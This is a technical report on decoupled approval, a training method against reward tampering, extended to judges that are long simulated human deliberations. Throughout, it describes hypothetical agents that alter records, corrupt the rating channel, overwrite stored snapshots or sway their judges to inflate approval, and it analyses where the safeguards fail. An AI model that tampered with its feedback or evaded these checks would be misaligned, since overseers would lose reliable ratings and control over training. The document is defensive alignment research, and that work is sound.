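# Decoupled approval when the judge is a long simulated deliberation

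## What decoupled approval is and what a deliberating judge changes

Decoupled approval is a method of training an AI agent on a judge's ratings of its actions. At each step, the training procedure samples two actions from the agent's current behaviour. The agent carries out one, and the judge rates the other. This separation addresses the risk that an agent will learn to influence its judge instead of doing its task. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the method in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) and tested it with a fast automatic judge.

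A judge could also be a simulation of one or more people who think about an action for months or years before they rate it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described computations of this kind in 2012, and decoupled approval builds on a proposal he made in 2014. Very little published work discusses the two ideas together.

### Training on ratings

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts and receives a number, called the reward. Training then adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Actions that bring a high reward become more probable in similar situations. For many tasks nobody can write a formula for the reward, so people rate what the agent does, and the ratings serve as the reward. Developers train chatbots this way, usually with a second model that learns to predict people's ratings and then supplies the rewards.

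Training optimizes the ratings, which are a substitute for what the developers want. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes policies that drift towards repetitive, wordy or exaggerated answers with high predicted ratings and little real use. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reported a similar complaint made in Toronto in November 2026 by Christiano, who developed the technique at OpenAI, and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They argued that such training rewards a high score rather than real help, and that AI systems are learning to game the grading.

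Tampering changes the judge, or the channel that carries the judge's answer, whereas a wordy answer only exploits a weakness the judge already has. In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define tampering as interference with whatever represents or communicates the agent's intended objective, after which the agent pursues the corrupted objective. Standard theory assumes that feedback is secure, which they call unrealistic because human supervisors and reward-computing programs are part of the same world the agent acts on.

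Uesato and colleagues illustrate the problem with a personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied they are. The assistant may learn behaviour that changes the user's tastes, making them easier to please or more willing to give high ratings. It doesn't have to plan this, because training strengthens any habit that happens to make the user rate more generously. A weak assistant may never find such a habit, but the same training rule could produce tampering in a more capable one. Uesato and colleagues therefore set out to change the training rule rather than rely on the agent being too weak to tamper.

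### Approval and myopic optimization

An ordinary reward scores what happens at one moment. A chess player who gives up a queen to win ten moves later gets no reward at the time, so a standard agent learns from a sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The discount γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets the weight given to later rewards.

Approval is a rating of all of an action's expected effects, including distant ones. An approver who sees the point of the queen sacrifice gives it a high rating at once. Since the rating already accounts for later effects, training can use γ = 0 and score each action only on the rating it receives at its own step, which is called myopic optimization. Formally, approval is a function δ with δ(s, a₁) > δ(s, a₂) whenever the approver, in state s, prefers action a₁ to action a₂. Only the order of the values needs to be meaningful. The ideal policy picks the action with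 the highest δ in every state.

All of this depends heavily on the approver's accuracy. Uesato and colleagues assume that the approver knows the environment well enough that the action it rates highest at each step is also the best in the long run. They leave open how to get approval that accurate.

Myopic optimization already removes one reason to tamper, because the agent gets no credit for ratings it will receive later and so training does not reward it for acting now to raise them. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), built a training method on this effect and found that it prevented several kinds of multi-step cheating that ordinary reinforcement learning produced. But myopic optimization does not help when carrying out an action corrupts the rating of that same action. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), a reproduction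 of part of that work, also notes that an agent with a short horizon can still stumble on a trick that brings a reward at the same step.

### The protocol

Decoupling is aimed at that remaining case. One step of training runs as follows.

1. The agent observes the current state of the world, S.
2. The procedure draws two actions independently from the agent's policy in S: the executed action A and the query action K. They may turn out to be the same action, by chance.
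3. The agent carries out A, and the world moves to a new state, S'.
4. The approver rates K as a thing to do in S. This rating is the true verdict, δ(S, K).
5. The learning algorithm receives the reported verdict, c(S', K, δ(S, K)), and uses it to adjust the probability of K.

The function c stands for everything that can happen to a rating on its way from the approver to the learning algorithm. Corruption is the difference between what comes out of c and what went in. The new state S' appears in c because the agent's action may have damaged the channel by then.

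In the simplest version, the policy has adjustable parameters θ, and step 5 changes them by α · c(S', K, δ(S, K)) · ∇log π(K | S), where π(K | S) is the probability the policy gives to K in state S and α is a small constant. The gradient ∇log π points in the direction that makes K more probable, and the reported verdict sets how far the parameters move in that direction.

Setting K equal to A gives ordinary approval training, in which A affects S', S' affects the report, and the report is about A. Drawing K and A separately breaks this loop, because the choice of K has no effect on S'. Uesato and colleagues prove that this removes the incentive to tamper if the corruption is query-independent, meaning it adds the same amount whichever action the approver is rating.

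A more obvious remedy is to have the agent propose an action, wait for the rating, and only then act, so that the action cannot corrupt the rating. Uesato and colleagues use this scheme to explain their own but call it impractical, because the agent has to wait until a person answers. Decoupled approval gives similar protection and lets the approver answer later.

### A two-action example

The examples throughout use numbers from a toy problem with two actions by Uesato and colleagues. Suppose an agent keeps a company's purchase ledger. At each step it can work, which means matching invoices to payments, or it can alter the records its approver relies on, so that anything it proposes looks better than it is. The true verdict is 1 for working and 0 for altering the records. Carrying out the alteration adds 10 to whatever verdict the agent receives at that step, and the effect doesn't carry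 over to the next step.

| Executed action | Query action | True verdict | Corruption | Reported verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| work | work | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| work | alter | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| alter | work | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| alter | alter | 0 | 10 | 10 |

In ordinary approval training the executed action and the query action are the same, so only the first and last rows occur. The agent receives 1 for working and 10 for altering the records, and it learns to alter them. Uesato and colleagues ran ordinary approval training on this problem 100 times with each of two learning algorithms. The agent did not come to favour the sound action on more than 80 percent of steps in any of those runs.

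The corruption need not be as large as 10. Tampering wins whenever the corruption, multiplied by the extra probability that the tampering action brings it about, exceeds the gap between the true verdicts. That gap is 1 here, so any sure gain above 1 is enough. If the alteration worked only one time in five, a corruption of 10 would still add 2 on average and would still win. (The one-in-five case is an added calculation from the formula in the paper's appendix.)

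When the procedure draws the two actions separately, all four rows occur. Working then scores 1 more than altering, whether the agent has just worked (1 against 0) or just altered the records (11 against 10). The proof that decoupling works relies on this constant margin. The true verdict for altering is 0 because an approver would give 0 to any action that gets no work done, so the method does not depend on the approver recognizing tampering.

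### A long deliberation as approver

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to define a precise goal for an AI system without listing what is good. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for describing how to find out what is good. *Formalizing value extrapolation*, the forum post that announced the essay, describes taking an emulation of a human, putting it in a hypothetical environment with powerful resources, and adopting whatever values it eventually settles on. This approach is attractive because a person's preferences probably have no short description, and the person could not supply one anyway. *Indirect decision theory* therefore defines the value of a possible world as the judgement its author would reach after an idealized process of reflection. Christiano claimed little for his definition beyond precision. He did not think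 it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI, and the forum post advises against running an AI on it.

In 2014 Christiano turned from goals to actions. In his example, an agent, Arthur, estimates the rating that a human overseer, Hugh, would give each available action "if he considered it at length", and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano called such an agent approval-directed. Hugh does not have to do the long thinking himself, since Arthur only needs to predict the rating he would reach. Uesato and colleagues present decoupled approval as a form of approval direction with a particular rule for choosing which action to ask about. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues also tied it to Counterfactual Oracles when they announced the work. Counterfactual Oracles is a design for question-answering systems in which the system never trains on an answer its human supervisor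 has seen.

The rest of this report considers an approver that combines the two proposals. Its true verdict δ(S, K) is the rating that a specified person or group would give to K in situation S after thinking about it for a specified time. Nobody can yet emulate a human brain, so a version built today would have to use language models to simulate the deliberators or predict their conclusion.

The case for such an approver follows from myopic optimization. The training ignores later consequences, so any foresight it teaches has to come from the ratings. If the approver cannot see that an action will bring benefits in six months, the training will not teach it. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and which experts at first took for a blunder. An agent trained by their method would probably never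 learn such a move, because human approvers would mark it down, though people with a year to study the position might not. Farquhar and colleagues allow for very expensive approvers, up to "entire research projects", as long as these do not use the actual outcome of the agent's action.

A judge that deliberates at length should also catch some of the flattery and surface polish that a hurried rater misses, though how much this would help is uncertain. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarizes Christiano's current view that better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single existing approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligent system under control.

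More thinking can also make a judge worse. Christiano worried in 2014 that a person who reflected for a very long time might come to care less about the real world, or decide that they were living in a simulation. He was more comfortable with a few hours at a desk under normal conditions. A verdict that goes wrong in this way still counts as the true verdict here, because it is what the deliberation concludes when run as defined. The same holds if a persuasive description of the query action leads the deliberators to approve something they should reject. Decoupling offers no protection in either case, because the report of the verdict is not corrupted. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their own method, which leaves the agent with an incentive to make a human rater think an action will turn out well.

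### How a deliberation differs from a quick rating

A user who rates a chatbot's answer reads little besides the answer. Deliberators judging the whole effect of a change to a purchase ledger would want the ledger itself, the contracts, the correspondence with suppliers and the last few audits. The agent might be able to alter any of these. The protocol defines the true verdict in terms of S, the state before the agent acts. If the deliberators open the files after the agent has acted, they are reading S', and their verdict is not the one the protocol defines.

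Deliberations also take longer. The protocol assumes that a verdict comes back within the step it belongs to. If the agent acts once a minute and a deliberation takes a week of real time, the agent takes 10,080 actions before the verdict arrives, and any of them could interfere with it. A fast simulation would shorten the wait, but a deliberation long enough to be useful will probably still outlast a step.

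The most obvious difference is how much computation each rating takes. Uesato and colleagues trained most of their agents for roughly 100 million steps each, with a rating at every step. This was practical because their approver was a neural network. At one hour of simulated thought per rating, the same training would need more than 11,000 years of deliberation. An agent with such a judge would have to learn from far fewer verdicts, or from a model that predicts them, which adds another way for the reported verdict to differ from the true one.

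Finally, deliberators reason about consequences. Decoupled approval needs this more than ordinary approval does, because the approver often rates an action that nobody took and, as Uesato and colleagues note, has to work out what it would have led to. But the same reasoning could change the margin that stays constant in the example. A hurried rater who glances at falsified records may rate every action more generously. Deliberators who study the records may infer that past alterations were corrections that saved the company money, and so rate altering the records higher without changing their rating of working.

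## Drawing the judged action separately from the executed one

Christiano described the constant margin in the ledger example years before anyone proved a theorem about it. In a 2014 discussion of approval-directed agents, he imagined an action X that makes the overseer, Hugh, raise all his ratings by 0.2, and an action Y that Hugh always rates 0.1 higher than X. For illustration, suppose Hugh normally rates Y at 0.5 and X at 0.4, but rates them at 0.7 and 0.6 after X has influenced him. An agent that maximizes the rating it receives does X, because it gets 0.6 for X and 0.5 for Y. Arthur, the approval-directed agent, compares the ratings Hugh would give both actions in the same state. Y is rated 0.1 higher whether or not X has influenced Hugh, so Arthur chooses Y and gains nothing by raising all the ratings.

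As Christiano noted, drawing the judged action separately from the executed one requires Hugh to rate actions that Arthur does not take. Decoupled approval collects these ratings during training, and Uesato and colleagues proved how two standard learning algorithms behave when they use them.

### The policy-gradient algorithm

The policy-gradient version follows the protocol already described, starting with the policy's parameters θ at zero. At each step it adds α · c(S', K, δ(S, K)) · ∇log π(K | S) to θ. The executed action A does not appear in this formula, so it can affect the update only through the new state S'.

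No algorithm can learn from verdicts if the channel can change them arbitrarily. If the channel replaces every verdict with the same constant, for instance, the agent learns nothing about what the approver prefers. Uesato and colleagues therefore assume that corruption is additive and query-independent: c(S', K, d) = d + C(S'), where C(S') is a fixed number for each state. This number can depend on the action the agent just took, because A helps determine S', but not on the action the approver is rating. Their example is a button that adds points to the agent's feedback score. In the ledger example, C is 10 after an alteration and 0 otherwise.

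Under this assumption, the average update is exactly the one ordinary approval training would make if nothing corrupted the verdicts (their Proposition 7). The average is over draws of A, K and S', with the current state and parameters fixed. The proof has four steps (E stands for the average, and the constant α is left out).

1. Write the reported verdict as a sum. The average update is E[(δ(S, K) + C(S')) · ∇log π(K | S)].
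2. Split it into two terms, E[δ(S, K) · ∇log π(K | S)] and E[C(S') · ∇log π(K | S)].
3. Factor the term that contains the corruption. C(S') depends on A and on chance in the world, while ∇log π(K | S) depends on K. A and K are independent, so the average of the product is the product of the averages, E[C(S')] · E[∇log π(K | S)].
4. Show that E[∇log π(K | S)] is zero. Since ∇log π = ∇π / π, weighting each action's gradient by its probability and adding up gives Σ π · ∇π / π = Σ ∇π = ∇(Σ π). The probabilities always sum to 1, and the gradient of a constant is zero.

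Only E[δ(S, K) · ∇log π(K | S)] remains, so the corruption drops out regardless of its size. In ordinary training K equals A, so the corruption and the gradient depend on the same action and the factoring in step 3 is invalid.

### The ledger example at even odds

Suppose the bookkeeping agent currently works on half its steps and alters the records on the other half.

| Rated action | True verdict | Average report, ordinary training | Average report, decoupled |
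|---|---|---|---|
| work | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| alter | 0 | 10 | 5 |

Half the executed actions are alterations, and each adds 10 points. Decoupled queries therefore receive 5 extra points on average, whichever action they are about, and working keeps its 1-point lead over altering. In ordinary training, the judged action is the executed one, so only altering receives the extra 10 points, and it leads by 9.

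The updates can also be calculated, although this calculation and the one in the next paragraph are not in the paper. Suppose a single parameter θ sets the probability p of working, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Then ∇log π is 1 − p for working and −p for altering. At p = 0.5, the average update in ordinary training is −2.25α, which makes altering more probable. In decoupled training it is +0.25α, the same as with uncorrupted verdicts. The average corruption in decoupled training is 10(1 − p), so it varies with p but is always equal for both actions.

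Proposition 7 holds only on average, so a single update can still go the wrong way. When the agent has just altered the records and the approver happens to rate altering, the report of 10 moves θ by 5α towards more altering. In an equally likely case, the approver rates working, the report is 11, and θ moves by 5.5α in the other direction. The learning signal is the small difference between these large movements. The standard deviation of a single update is about 3.7α here, compared with 0.25α when verdicts are uncorrupted, so estimating the right direction equally well would take about 220 times as many verdicts. That would be a serious burden if each verdict took a long deliberation. The noise shrinks as the agent learns to stop altering the records.

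An average update in the right direction also does not guarantee that training ends with the right policy. Uesato and colleagues treat these as separate properties. A training rule has aligned update incentives if, in every state, its average update does not lower the expected true verdict. It has aligned convergence incentives if the policy eventually settles on the actions the approver rates highest.

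They prove that the policy-gradient version has aligned update incentives when the policy is a mixture of two fixed policies and training adjusts only the mixing weight. The average update is then a positive multiple of the difference between the two policies' expected true verdicts. The ledger example has this form, with "always work" and "always alter" as the fixed policies. For neural networks, they cannot prove that training converges to the best policy, because the optimization can get stuck at a local optimum. In 95 of 100 runs on the two-action problem, the decoupled agent favoured the sound action on more than 80 percent of steps. They attribute the failures to very unfavourable starting values, from which the agent explored too little to learn.

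### What the approver does not need to notice

Uesato and colleagues call an approver tampering-agnostic if its verdicts contain no information about the corruption, as in the ledger example. In his Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, gives another example of an assistant that could rewrite the file where it stores its user's satisfaction ratings. When asked about this action, the user only has to see that rewriting the file doesn't help with anything.

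This is an advantage over penalizing detected tampering, since a penalty works only on the forms that the detector recognizes. A more capable agent may find others, and training with penalties will then reward it for using them, while decoupled training will not unless the approver sees some other merit in them. Deliberators with months to think might well detect more tampering than a hurried user, and their low verdicts would then actively discourage it.

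Shah adds that the protection starts only after the agent has tried tampering. An agent that learns from experience may alter the records while exploring, and decoupling only keeps training from reinforcing this. That is probably good enough when each act does little harm and serious damage would take many acts. If a single act is unacceptable, such as rewriting the program that computes the reward, decoupling comes too late to prevent it. Shah thinks a system that reasons about its actions in advance might benefit more, because removing the incentive could stop it from ever tampering.

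### The Q-learning algorithm

Q-learning stores estimates instead of adjusting a policy directly. Q(S, K) is the current estimate of the verdict on action K in state S. After each report, the algorithm moves the estimate for the rated action part of the way towards the reported verdict:

new Q(S, K) = (1 − α) · Q(S, K) + α · reported verdict.

The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and with a small probability ε it picks an action at random.

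In the decoupled version, the algorithm makes this choice twice, once for the executed action and once for the query. It also divides the step size α by the probability of drawing that query (an importance-sampling correction). If the algorithm queries an action on only one step in twenty, each query moves that action's estimate twenty times as far as it would without the correction, so every action's estimate has the same average step size. The step size also shrinks as the agent revisits a state.

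The two draws use slightly different exploration rates. Random exploration fades out for executed actions but never fully stops for queries, so the algorithm keeps querying actions that the agent has almost stopped taking. Querying an action doesn't execute it, so querying a harmful one takes only the approver's time.

Proposition 9 gives the average change in an estimate at one step:

E[change in Q(S, K)] = h₁ · (δ(S, K) − Q(S, K)) + h₂.

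Here h₁ is positive, and neither h₁ nor h₂ depends on the query action. The corruption is entirely in h₂, so it raises or lowers all the estimates together. If the approver prefers K₁ to K₂, the average update raises the estimate for K₁ relative to K₂, unless the table already ranks K₁ higher.

By Proposition 10, the difference between the estimates for any two actions in the same state converges, with probability 1, to the difference between their true verdicts. The estimates may be too high, but an agent that takes the action with the highest estimate will eventually choose what the approver prefers. The proof resembles that of Proposition 7, where the corruption multiplied a gradient that averaged zero. In Q-learning, the corruption multiplies the difference between two actions' step sizes, and the correction makes this difference average zero.

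This guarantee is stronger than the one the policy-gradient version has for neural networks, but it applies only to a finite table of states that the agent keeps revisiting. A real company's records never repeat exactly, so an agent keeping them would have to generalize between states, which the proof does not cover.

### How the policy can link two independent draws

Uesato and colleagues also tried Q-learning with decoupled draws but without the correction. They ran each version 100 times on the two-action problem, with random starting estimates. The agent favoured the sound action on more than 80 percent of steps in 98 runs with the correction and in 15 runs without it.

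A and K are independent at any one step but correlated over many steps, because the policy changes during training and affects both draws. When the policy favours altering, altering is more likely to be both the executed action and the query. Queries about altering therefore tend to come when the reports are inflated. Statisticians call this confounding, with the policy as the common cause.

Suppose training has two equally long periods. With ε = 0.1, the agent alters the records on 95 percent of steps in one and works on 95 percent of steps in the other. The averages below are an added calculation for this case.

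| Period | Average report on working | Average report on altering |
|---|---|---|
| agent mostly alters | 10.5 | 9.5 |
| agent mostly works | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| both periods, no correction | 1.95 | 9.05 |
| both periods, with correction | 6 | 5 |

Working averages 1 higher than altering within each period. It averages about 7 lower when the periods are combined without correction, because most reports on altering come from the period of heavy corruption and most reports on working come from the other period. The correction weights the two periods equally, which restores working's lead of 1.

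In the uncorrected runs, the estimate for working, the sound action, rose slowly, overtook the estimate for altering and then suddenly dropped. This pattern follows from the same numbers. While the agent mostly alters, queries about working are rare, but their reports average 10.5, so the estimate for working gradually passes the estimate for altering. The agent then switches to working, and the corruption almost disappears. Nearly all the queries are now about working and bring reports of about 1.5, so the estimate for working falls quickly. The estimate for altering, which the algorithm now rarely updates, stays close to 9.5, so the agent soon goes back to altering.

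Even without the correction, decoupling helped when tampering was unlikely at the start of training. With starting estimates of 0 for the sound action and −1 for the corrupting one, the uncorrected version often learned the sound action, while ordinary approval training quickly learned the corrupting one. Uesato and colleagues suggest this could matter in practice because developers can build checks into a training environment that make early tampering rare.

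A policy can also link actions taken at different steps. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested a Q-learning agent on a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which it plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more at the current step, and having cooperated at the previous step adds one point. Only the current step's reward was meant to count (γ = 0), so the agent should have learned to defect. In three of five runs it kept cooperating about 80 to 90 percent of the time. An agent that is cooperating now probably also cooperated a step ago, so its estimate of the value of cooperating included the reward from the earlier move. The experiment had no separate query action, but the cause is the same, because the algorithm averages over a policy that links actions the algorithm treats as unrelated.

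The size of the average report in decoupled training depends on the agent's own policy, which standard Q-learning does not account for. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Bell and colleagues that agents that learn action values may fail to find the best policy when rewards depend directly on the policy.

The policy-gradient version needs no extra correction, because ∇log π = ∇π / π already divides by the probability of the query. This works only if the algorithm uses the probabilities from the policy that drew the query. If a verdict arrives after the policy has changed, the algorithm needs a record of the old policy.

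### Distortions that keep the order

Real channels do more than add a constant. A rating form may cap the score, or a damaged form may compress the ratings into a narrower range. The proofs by Uesato and colleagues do not cover these cases, but part of the policy-gradient result still holds. The argument and numbers in the rest of this subsection are an addition to their work.

Suppose that after the agent acts, the channel turns each true verdict d into a report g(d). The rule g may depend on the new state S', but it must be the same for every query action and must never reverse an order, so if d₁ ≥ d₂, then g(d₁) ≥ g(d₂). Suppose also that the deliberation always gives the same verdict on the same question. If the approver rates action K₁ higher than action K₂, then the report on K₁ is at least as high as the report on K₂ in every possible new state. The choice of query doesn't affect which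 new state occurs, so the average report on K₁ across those states is also at least as high.

Suppose the form in the ledger example cannot record more than 10. After an alteration, working should get 11 but gets 10, the same as altering. The corruption is then 9 for working and 10 for altering, so it is no longer query-independent in the strict sense, although the same rule produces both reports. At even odds, working averages 5.5 and altering 5. Working's lead is half what it was without the cap, because the two actions now get different reports only on steps where the agent worked.

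In general, the lead equals the probability p of working. An agent that works on only 5 percent of its steps gets a twentieth of the signal it would get without the cap, and might improve very slowly. But the average update never makes altering more probable. A tampering action that overwrites every verdict with a constant has the same effect, as long as the agent does not tamper on every step.

The result is weaker than Proposition 7 because it preserves the order of the verdicts but not the distances between them. With two actions, the average update still never lowers the expected true verdict. With three or more, a single average update can lower it if the distortion greatly exaggerates some of those distances, even though the best action still has the highest average report.

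The order of the scores is essential. If an alteration reversed the scale, so that working scored 0 and altering scored 1, the same rule would still apply to every query. But an agent that altered the records on more than half its steps would learn to alter them even more.

The condition that the deliberation always gives the same verdict matters for simulated deliberators, because a language model asked the same question twice may give different ratings. Suppose working is rated 5 in one run out of five and 0 in the other four, for an average of 1, while altering the records is always rated 0.5. If an alteration caps reported ratings at 1, the averages reported after it are 0.2 for working and 0.5 for altering. This reverses their order, and an agent that alters the records on more than five-eighths of steps would learn to do so more often. Averaging many runs before the rating enters the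 channel would largely remove the problem. Purely additive corruption does not cause it, because adding the same number to every rating shifts the averages equally.

### What the proof requires of a deliberation

In the proof of Proposition 7, δ(S, K) is a number assigned to a state and an action. The proof doesn't depend on who produces that number or how long they think. The formal model used in *REALab* makes the choice of δ part of the agent's design, separate from the environment, so a designer can replace a quick rating with a year of simulated thought without changing the mathematics.

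The proof requires that the two draws are independent and that the corruption is spread evenly over the possible queries. Independence depends partly on careful programming. If a language model proposes both actions in a single reply, the first will probably influence the second. Separate calls with separate random numbers avoid this.

A small departure from independence does limited damage. Suppose the query copies the executed action on a fraction ρ of steps and is drawn independently on the rest. The average update in the ledger example is then α · p(1 − p) · (1 − 10ρ), by a calculation added here. Training favours working as long as ρ is below one in ten, the gap between the true verdicts divided by the size of the corruption. If the corruption were 1,000, one copied query in a thousand would be enough to cancel the protection.

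Ensuring that corruption is evenly spread is harder, because that depends on the world and not on the training program. Uesato and colleagues consider the assumption that it is even too strong for many real settings, and self-aggrandizing actions violate it. Farquhar and colleagues also say that decoupled approval requires stronger assumptions than their own method.

The proof also assumes that δ depends only on S and K, which may fail if the deliberators read files from S' or learn which action the agent executed. The executed action would then influence even an accurate report of their conclusion, and this influence would cancel only if it shifted the verdicts on all possible queries by the same amount.

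## Fixing what the deliberation reads before the action runs

Before the agent acts, a designer can take a snapshot of everything the deliberation depends on. If the simulated deliberation then uses only that snapshot, nothing the agent does afterwards can change the true verdict. Uesato and colleagues do not discuss such snapshots, so the analysis here, including its numbers, is an addition that follows from their definitions.

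### What the designer has to record

The state S contains everything in the agent's world, far more than anyone could give a deliberator. So the deliberators get a snapshot, a partial record of S made before the action. For the bookkeeping agent, the snapshot might hold the ledger, invoices, supplier contracts and bank statements as of 9:00, with the next action due at 9:01.

This record limits how good the verdict can be. If the deliberators find halfway through that they need a contract nobody copied, they have to judge without it. The procedure can reduce this problem by drawing the query action first, copying the documents that bear on it, and only then letting the agent act. That order is safe because nobody carries out the query action, but the agent has to wait for the copying.

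The designer also has to fix who is deliberating. In a simulation built from language models, this means storing the models, the instructions they receive and any memories they start with. If a developer retrains the models on recent company documents between the action and the deliberation, and the agent has already altered the ledger, the deliberators will have learned from the altered version even if it isn't in their file. Storing one version of the models before the agent's training begins prevents this.

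The program that runs the deliberation sets how many deliberators there are, how long they think and how their conclusion becomes a number. The deliberation usually also involves chance, because a language model picks each word at random from the likely ones. A computer generates these random choices from a starting number called the seed, and the same seed gives the same choices. If the program takes its seed from the clock when the deliberation starts, an action that slows the server down changes the seed and perhaps the verdict. The procedure should therefore draw and store the seed before the agent acts.

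The program should also draw a new seed at every step. With a single seed throughout training, the agent would learn to propose whatever that one sequence of random choices happened to favour. Storing the seed may not make a run exactly repeatable, because parallel processors can add numbers in a different order each time, and a rounding difference can change one word and then everything after it. So the program also has to fix the order of the arithmetic.

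Any connection between the deliberation and the outside world lets in information from after the action. The designer can cut the connection or replace it with a copy of the outside material made beforehand, such as an archive of websites.

### Four ways to set up the deliberation

| Design | What the deliberators read | What the executed action can still change |
|---|---|---|
| live people who can look things up | the world as it is while they think | the evidence, the people and the report of their verdict |
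| people sealed off with a file | a file made before the action | the people's condition, the file if the agent can reach it, and the report |
| simulation with a snapshot | the snapshot | the stored inputs, the computer and the report |
| simulation with live access | the snapshot and anything they look up | the evidence they look up, the stored inputs, the computer and the report |

Live human judges are the most exposed to an action that changes what they read. Suppose a team of auditors rates the bookkeeping agent's query actions and opens the ledger after the agent has acted. Suppose also that nothing interferes with their reports. If the agent has just altered the records, the auditors mistake the changes for corrections that saved money, and rate altering at 3 and working at 1. Otherwise they rate altering at 0 and working at 1, as before.

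If the agent is equally likely to alter the records or to work, altering then averages 1.5 and working averages 1, so decoupled training makes altering more likely. This happens whenever the agent alters the records on more than a third of its steps. Drawing the query separately doesn't help, because the auditors actually hold the opinion they report.

Sealing the auditors in a room with a file copied beforehand keeps their rating of altering the records at 0. But they still live in the agent's world, so an action could cut off their heating, delay their meals or get a message to them. Cold and hungry auditors might rate every action lower by the same amount, which decoupling would cancel, but a message arguing for altering the records would raise only that action's rating. Nobody can repeat the deliberation to find out what the auditors would have concluded undisturbed, because the auditors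 remember the first attempt.

In a simulation with a snapshot, the room is part of the program. An agent that wants to influence the result has to tamper with the files or the computer, because it can't cut off the room's heating or pass a message under the door. A designer who suspects interference can run the same deliberation again on another machine.

Giving the simulated deliberators live access brings back most of the auditors' problem. A simulated year of thought could involve thousands of searches, each returning information from S', the state after the action. The searches will also depend on the query. Deliberators rating an alteration will probably open the ledger, while those rating ordinary work may look only at the invoices. A falsified ledger would then change one verdict more than the other.

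### Why execution cannot change the true verdict

Once the designer has stored all the inputs, the true verdict is the value of a function:

δ(S, K) = F(x, m, s, K),

where x is the snapshot, m the model of the deliberators, s the seed, K the query action and F the program. The executed action A is not an input, and the procedure fixed every input without reference to A before the agent carried it out. So A cannot change the value of the function. An agent can make the computer display a different number, just as someone can rig a calculator to show 57 for 7 × 8, but 7 × 8 is still 56.

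Everything A can still affect belongs to the corruption function c, including the stored copies of the inputs, the computer that runs F, the database that holds the result and the connection to the learning algorithm. Decoupling now has to protect only this machinery. The policy-gradient proof carries over directly if the procedure draws the seed independently of both actions, with the average verdict over seeds replacing δ(S, K).

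The snapshot makes a practical difference because the computer reads the stored copy instead of the live ledger, and because anyone who still has the inputs can recompute F. A new definition alone would achieve nothing. The designer could also define the auditors' true verdict as whatever they would have said if the agent had done nothing, and count every influence on them as corruption, but the agent would still influence them just as much.

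Decoupling also protects the machinery only against corruption that affects every query equally. Suppose altering the records also overwrites the stored snapshot before the deliberation starts. The computer then runs F on a forged ledger and reports 3 for altering and 1 for working, as the auditors did. This now counts as corruption, but it doesn't cancel, because it adds 3 to the verdict on altering and 0 to the verdict on working. The designer has to keep the snapshot somewhere the agent cannot write to.

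A simple check can make such a forgery much less harmful. Before the agent acts, the designer computes a cryptographic hash of the snapshot, a short code that almost certainly changes if anyone changes the file. When the deliberation ends, the training program computes the hash again and discards the verdict if the two codes differ. Whether it discards a verdict depends on the executed action and not on the query, so the check favours neither query. At even odds, the program discards half the verdicts and the average update falls from 0.25α to 0.125α, still towards working. The check fails if the agent can also change the stored code or the program that compares the codes.

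Uesato and colleagues tested decoupling with an approver taken from an agent they had trained on the same task with secure rewards. In the simulated 3D world, the agent being tested could push around the blocks that carried its feedback, but it could not alter the approver's network. Their experiments are therefore evidence about tampering with reported feedback, not about agents that influence the approver's judgment.

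A snapshot doesn't remove changes the agent made at earlier steps, because those are already in the files when the designer copies them.

### Rating every action before it runs

A designer who can wait for ratings does not need a separate query action. The agent can propose each action and wait for its rating, as in the scheme that Uesato and colleagues call human-in-the-loop approval.

The mathematics is close to that of the decoupled proof, though the paper does not make this comparison. The report arrives while the world is still in state S, so any additive corruption is a number C(S) that the proposed action cannot have influenced. Its contribution to the average update is C(S) · E[∇log π(A | S)], which is zero because the expectation is zero. The order of events separates the corruption from the gradient here, while the decoupled proof needs two independent draws to do so.

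Waiting has other advantages too. In the ledger example, the extra 10 points never reach a report, because the alteration happens after the rating and its effect ends with the step. Single updates then vary no more than they would with uncorrupted verdicts, so the agent needs far fewer verdicts than under decoupling. Waiting also lets the approver refuse an action. Uesato and colleagues mention having the agent do nothing if approval is too low, which could prevent a single disastrous act. A decoupled approver can't do this, because the agent carries out an action that nobody has rated.

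The protection lasts only if the learning algorithm uses the score before the action runs, or if the score is stored where the action cannot change it. If scores stay in a database until a weekly update, an action can still change its own score.

If the bookkeeping agent waits a week for each verdict, the invoices it proposed to match may be out of date before it can act. A simulation might be fast enough to avoid this. If it ran a million times faster than a person thinks, a year of deliberation would take about 32 seconds, and the designer could wait for it. With slower deliberations, the snapshot lets the agent carry on while the deliberators consider the situation as it was when the snapshot was taken.

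### Christiano's hypothetical person

Christiano's 2012 definition of a goal isolates the deliberator even more completely. It amounts to code that describes the hypothetical person and a powerful computer, and that would output a number if run for an extremely long time. The AI tries to maximize that number.

The AI has to understand what the code describes well enough to estimate the result, but it never has to run the code. Christiano suggested that it could learn by watching real people or asking them questions. He believed this was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

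*Indirect decision theory* gives a shorter version, in which the AI should choose the action that leads to the highest expected value, as judged by the author's idealized reflection. The action changes which world is judged but not the judge, a hypothetical person whom no real event can causally affect. The computer engineer Wei Dai objected that an agent might still influence that person without any causal path.

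### Deliberation in the real world

Christiano later preferred a deliberation that actually takes place. He wanted an AI to keep people safe and leave them as many options as possible while they work out what they want, and then to do what they decide. He thought this would be safer and easier to build than a goal based on a hypothetical process.

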